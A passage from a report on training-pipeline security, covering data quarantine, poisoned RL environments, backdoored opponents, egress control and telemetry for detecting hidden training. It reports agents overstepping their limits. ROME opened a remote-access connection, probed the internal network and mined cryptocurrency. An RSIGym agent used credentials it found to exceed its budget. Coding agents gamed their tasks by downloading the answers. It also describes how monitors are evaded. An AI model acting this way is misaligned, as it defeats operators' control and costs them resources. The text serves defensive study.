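A developer can also keep the machines that collect data separate from the machines that train the model. The collecting machines have internet access but hold no model weights or cluster passwords. They download material into a quarantine area, where other software scans it for malicious code, converts risky file formats into plain ones, applies the filters and writes the provenance record. Someone then approves each batch and signs its hash, and the cluster accepts only signed batches. Software packages can take the same route, so training jobs install approved versions from an internal copy and never contact a public registry.

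The link between the two areas can be one-way. In a data diode, a common hardware version, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light detector, so nothing can travel back along the fibre. If a malicious file took over a machine in the cluster, it couldn't use that link to send out the weights or fetch new instructions. If the cluster had no other way out, the one-way link would also block outbound connections that an agent opens without being asked, as ROME did during training.

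Under this arrangement, engineers have to wait for new packages, the finished model needs its own guarded exit, and agents can't practise on the live web. ROME's team trained its model partly in an imitation online shop built from real product catalogues, and such a shop would work behind a one-way link.

| Defence | What gets past it | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Anything false before the hash was made | The publisher makes them, and anyone who downloads the data can check them |
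| Frozen snapshot | Edits timed to the snapshot | The publisher, or a user with enough storage and the right to keep a copy |
| Provenance record | False material from a trusted source | Whoever collects the data |
| Filtering | Poison that reads like ordinary text | Whoever assembles the training set |
| Separate collection and one-way transfer | Poison inside an approved file | Whoever controls the network |

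An organisation with its own cluster can use all five measures. A customer on rented machines can block internet access from its virtual network and admit files through a single storage folder, but it can't install a data diode in the provider's data centre. With a fine-tuning API, the hospital can clean and hash its own file, but it must rely on the provider for everything that went into the base model.

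### Training tasks written by strangers

Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training code strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The tasks run in environments, which are programs that imitate a workplace, an online shop or a computer system and score the agent's actions. Outside companies now build many of these environments. One such company, the start-up Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July 2026 from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

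A common format makes these environments easier to exchange. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes one such format, OpenEnv, in which a developer defines the task and the feedback and packages them for other developers to run. In one example, Calendar Gym, an agent has to schedule meetings when it can see only part of other people's calendars.

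An outside environment brings in someone else's code and someone else's criteria for success. The code is a familiar risk, and developers can contain it by running each task in its own sandbox with restricted network access, as ROME's team did. A sandbox doesn't protect against a manipulated score, because the score has to leave the sandbox to affect training. Suppose the hospital buys an environment to train an agent that orders supplies, and the seller has made the scoring program slightly more generous whenever the agent picks a certain manufacturer. The agent would learn to prefer that manufacturer without reading a false document, and a hash check wouldn't detect the manipulation because the environment would match the seller's copy.

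The buyer might not find the agent's behaviour suspicious, because small details of an environment can have large effects for innocent reasons. In Calendar Gym, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar, and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary words.

An attacker may not even need to control the scoring. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, studied games in which a developer trains an agent against an opponent downloaded from someone else. The learning agent estimates the value of making move a in situation s as

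Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over what might happen. The hostile opponent usually plays to win. Now and then it makes a particular sequence of moves, the trigger, and watches the response. If the learner happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The learner's rewards rise, so it comes to value those moves whenever it sees the trigger.

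The opponent makes only legal moves and never touches the learner's code, observations or rewards. When only 3% of the training data contained triggers, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in the best case, and activating it cut the trained agent's score by over 80%.

Liu and colleagues did not test language models, whose tasks are far more varied than these games. But some environments for language models also contain a second participant. ROME's team, for example, used language models to play customers in some practice tasks. A model downloaded for that role would be in much the same position as the hostile opponent. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing that model itself, even when it buys the rest of the environment.

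Buyers can also examine the scoring. In ROME's pipeline, a separate language model looked for ways to pass a task's tests without doing the task. The same kind of review could expose a crude bias in a purchased environment if the seller provides the scoring code. If the seller runs the scoring on its own servers, the buyer sees only the scores and can't tell whether the scoring program changes during the training run.

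## What can monitoring catch while training runs?

A stolen key, an altered loss function and a manipulated scoring program all cause damage during the run, when someone who notices can still stop the job and return to an earlier checkpoint. If the hospital trains on rented machines, the provider monitors the machines from outside and the hospital monitors the calculation from inside.

| Signal | Who sees it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
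|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Provider, and the customer for its own account | How many chips ran, of which type, for how long | What the chips computed |
| Network flows | Provider, and the customer on its own virtual network | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | The contents, if encrypted, and traffic inside one machine |
| Power and chip activity | Both | Whether the chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Which model or data they are training on |
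| Loss and gradients | Customer | Broken data, bad settings, some hardware faults | Small targeted changes, and anything outside the calculation |
| Data-access logs | Customer, and the provider if it runs the storage | Which account read which file | Whether the account's real owner was using it |
| Model logs | Customer | What the model wrote, including any commands | What the commands did afterwards |

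With a fine-tuning API, the provider has all of these signals and the hospital gets only the measurements that the provider passes on.

### What the customer can see

Engineers watch the loss most closely. If a disk fault starts feeding blank reports to the hospital's model, the loss will probably jump within a few steps. A sudden increase in gradient size can indicate a corrupt batch, a learning rate that is too high or a failing chip.

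Both signals are usually averages over a batch, so they hide small changes. Suppose the loss is 0.5 on each of 63 genuine reports and 3.0 on one poisoned report. The batch's average rises only to 0.54, and ordinary batches can easily differ by more than that. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the loss on poisoned reports falls too, and the loss curve looks like one from successful training.

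Data-access logs are better at exposing theft. A training job normally reads each report once per pass through the data, so an extra full read at three in the morning from an unfamiliar account would stand out. But a thief who has taken over the training machine can read the same files using the job's role, so the log entries will look normal.

### What the provider can infer from outside

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a training run without reading the customer's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce rules on AI computing, lists what providers already record for commercial reasons: the type of chip, the hours used, how the GPUs connect, and how much power and network capacity they use. These records make a large training run easy to detect, unless the customer splits it among several providers. If a law required providers to report anyone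 who used a million chip-hours, a customer could buy 250,000 from each of five companies and stay below the limit at each.

A cloud provider can use network traffic to tell a customer's jobs apart. The provider knows which machines the customer has rented, but the customer may run several jobs on them. *LLMPrism* (2025), a tool for diagnosing slow training, uses the fact that GPUs exchange data only with other GPUs in the same job. It monitors traffic for a short time, such as a minute, and groups all the GPUs that communicate with each other. This method misses traffic between GPUs inside one machine, because that traffic never reaches the network switches.

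Encryption hides what the machines send, but the timing and volume of traffic remain visible. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) used these patterns to identify the type of neural network that several organisations were training together. In federated learning, each organisation keeps its data and sends only model updates. Traffic inside a cloud cluster looks different, so the result may not apply there, but encryption alone may not keep a customer's model design secret from whoever runs the cluster's network.

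Most research on recognising training from power and chip activity comes from people who want to enforce limits on AI development, so the assumed adversary is someone who trains in secret. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine basic readings from NVIDIA GPUs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the readings contains data or weights. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a GPU was training a model. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples from other workloads as training.

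Training is hard to disguise because it takes more computation than running the model. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward, so a training step takes roughly three times as much as simply processing the same text. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with ordinary use of a model. In one of the most effective, the evader ran a copy of the classifier that detects training, and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other disguises, it still caught only 43% to 87% of the hardest ones when they were new to it.

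A provider can use these readings to watch a tenant, because the tenant doesn't control the software that collects them. They are much weaker evidence for a regulator who suspects the provider, because the provider could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They took ten million samples a second and distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update, when the GPU spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and its power draw briefly dips.

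Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28% to 69% in these tests. The most successful disguise scattered small adapter updates among long stretches of ordinary use, and a detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised that rate to at least 98%. All recordings came from a single GPU, so other chip models might behave differently.

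An inspector may have access only to the power supply of a whole building. In a large run, the GPUs compute together and then exchange gradients, repeating this about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it recognised undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so judging each one separately would give about three false alarms daily.

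Kimpson and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run by observing for a day, and still caught at least 87% of the runs that used the best disguise they found. That disguise varied the amount of work in each step, and in small training experiments it took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same loss. The researchers had no power data from a real data centre, and their detector responds to any load with a similar rhythm.

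These methods would do little for the hospital, which already knows its machines are training and needs to know whether they are training the right model. A run with an altered loss function draws much the same power as an unaltered one. Power readings could help if someone used the hospital's GPUs for other work, such as mining cryptocurrency. But all three teams tested training disguised as other work, so their results don't show how well a detector would catch other work disguised as training.

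### A model that runs commands

In ordinary training, the model's output goes only to the loss function. If the hospital's model gives a strange answer, the loss rises and nothing else happens. But in reinforcement learning with tools, the model's output can be a command. A sandbox runs the command and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next.

When an agent is connected to the outside world during training, web pages and software packages come in and the agent's requests go out. Developers also run many attempts at once. According to *Let It Flow*, the sandbox system that Alibaba's team used to train ROME can manage tens of thousands of sandboxes simultaneously, far more than people could watch.

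The training code may record only part of what the agent does. In many current systems, a separate program called a harness runs the agent's tools and determines what text the model receives. The training code records this text and the model's replies, but not what happens in between. For example, it might record a reply containing an instruction to start a script, but not which websites the script then contacts. The score doesn't supply the missing information, because an agent that completes its task can get full marks even if it also does something forbidden.

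### How a firewall exposed ROME

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The ROME team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder.

The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the firewall alert times with its own system measurements and records of the agent's attempts. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which ROME used tools and ran code. The model's logs for those attempts contained the commands that had caused the traffic.

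In one case, ROME opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside address. Such a connection can give an outsider remote access to the server, and a firewall that filters only incoming traffic won't stop it because the request comes from inside. ROME also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or needed to complete them.

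The evidence that ROME issued these commands is good, because the alerts and the model's logs came from separate systems and matched repeatedly. It is less clear why ROME issued them. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain how mining would have improved the agent's score. ROME may have repeated commands from its training text, which came partly from public code and developer forums. The paper also doesn't report how often this happened or how much computing power it used. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

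The first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves. Its alerts showed only that a server had sent suspicious traffic at a certain time, and an intruder's traffic would have looked the same. The model's logs contained the explanation, but they covered a huge number of attempts, and nobody had a reason to search the relevant ones until the alerts arrived. Alibaba's researchers also used a cloud company in their own group. An ordinary customer might find it harder to get the provider's records, or might not have paid for a firewall service that watches outgoing traffic.

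Afterwards, the team created tasks that gave the agent an incentive to break rules, for example by making it convenient to change a protected system file, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour for later training. This may make such incidents rarer, but only if the model learns the safe behaviour, whereas a network rule works regardless of what the model has learned.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that coding agents in training downloaded the original source code from the internet instead of repairing the bugs in their tasks. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., 2026) describes a research agent, running on Claude Opus 5, that found credentials left in its container and used them to query about 14 models outside its budget. The researchers stopped the run after a separate monitoring agent reported this.

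### Controlling what leaves

The most direct remedy is to block all traffic leaving the training environment (egress), except to a short list of approved services. He and colleagues did this after finding the downloads. They also hid the project's version history, where some agents had looked up the answer. The block has to be enforced outside the sandbox, because an agent that controls the sandbox might be able to change a rule inside it. ROME's sandbox system was designed to limit each sandbox's network access, but traffic got out anyway, and *Let It Flow* doesn't explain how. A developer should therefore test the block, for instance by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside a sandbox.

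An agent can send data out through an approved service, for example by uploading files to a public code-sharing site if one is on the list. Limiting outgoing data helps against theft of large models. At one megabyte a second, copying the 810-gigabyte weights of the largest Llama 3 would take more than nine days, which leaves time to detect the theft. The same limit would hardly affect a remote-access connection like ROME's, because typed commands use very little data.

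Agents still need software and web pages, which developers can supply from internal copies called mirrors. But some of He and colleagues' agents got their answers by downloading the package they were supposed to fix, which would have been just as easy with a mirror that included it.

Meng and colleagues tried an isolated run in which the agent's sandboxes could reach only the platform's services and package mirrors. The agent tried to send an evaluation job to a program in its own sandbox that would have recorded the incoming requests, but the network rules blocked the attempt. The finished model scored slightly lower than its starting model, but a similar run with internet access also ended slightly below its starting point, so isolation was probably not the reason.

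Each task should also have **separate credentials**. In RSIGym, every run gets its own key, and the platform checks the key's permissions and remaining budget whenever the agent calls a service. The agent never receives the platform's passwords for the companies behind these services. The mistake was to leave the credential for the agent's own model where the agent could find it. Separate keys also make investigation easier, because investigators can trace each entry in a service's log to the task responsible.

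The RSIGym case also shows why a monitor needs more than one kind of record. The platform's spending record showed nothing unusual because the research agent's requests bypassed the platform. The monitoring agent caught them because it was also reading the research agent's actions as they happened. By the time the researchers stopped the run, the research agent had made 15 successful requests worth about six cents. The platform also keeps its own records of training jobs and evaluations, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account of them.

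**Shared timestamps** make it possible to combine records from different systems, such as firewall alerts and sandbox command logs. Suppose 1,000 sandboxes reach the internet through the same address and each runs a command every ten seconds, for a total of 100 commands a second. If the firewall's clock and the sandboxes' clocks can differ by up to two seconds in either direction, about 400 commands could have caused any given alert. If the clocks agree to within a hundredth of a second, the number falls to about two.

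Timing alone doesn't prove that one event caused another, because unrelated jobs on a busy cluster often act at the same time. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026), a design for following work across many machines, uses a common clock to compare how much GPU time different tenants use. It never infers from timing alone that one tenant's action caused another's, and it gives each tenant only its own records. In ROME's case, the team used timestamps to decide which attempts to examine, then found the cause in the logged commands.

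### The cost of keeping the provider out

A provider that can't read a customer's workload is also less able to notice when someone misuses it. Google Cloud offers a service that scans virtual machines for cryptocurrency-mining software and other malicious programs. It runs from the hypervisor, so malware inside the machine can't easily interfere with it. The service searches the machine's memory for known mining programs at startup and every 30 minutes afterward. A miner that ran for ten minutes at a random time would have about a one-in-three chance of being in memory during a scan.

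The service can't scan machines that use confidential computing or disks that customers encrypt with keys they manage themselves. A hospital that takes both precautions to protect patients' records therefore loses Google's scans and has to run its own security software inside the machine.

The same conflict affects performance counters, which count events inside a processor, such as instructions carried out. Providers use them to balance work between machines and to spot some attacks. Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues report in *TEEcorrelate* that Intel hides a confidential virtual machine's counters from the provider. AMD has left them visible, and researchers have used them to extract secrets such as encryption keys in less than eight minutes. AMD plans to hide them too, and NVIDIA already disables them on an H100 in confidential mode.

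Weissteiner and colleagues propose making the counters less precise instead. The processor would update them only after a long stretch of work, and each reading could be off by up to 1,024 events. A provider could still see whether a machine was unusually busy, but the researchers calculate that the known attacks would take between one day and more than two years. They estimate that the change would slow the processor by less than 0.1%, though they based that figure on a hypothetical version for AMD's chips.

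Without counters or memory scans, a provider can still see network traffic, power use and billing records. The alert that exposed ROME came from network traffic, so a firewall could raise a similar alert about a confidential machine. An honest customer can then inspect the machine and find the cause, as ROME's team did.

The loss matters more when the customer is causing the harm. Weissteiner and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers hid Rowhammer attacks inside protected programs on Intel processors. A provider in that position has to rely on signals from outside the protected program, and more sensitive signals would bring back some of the privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to recover a model's architecture and weights.
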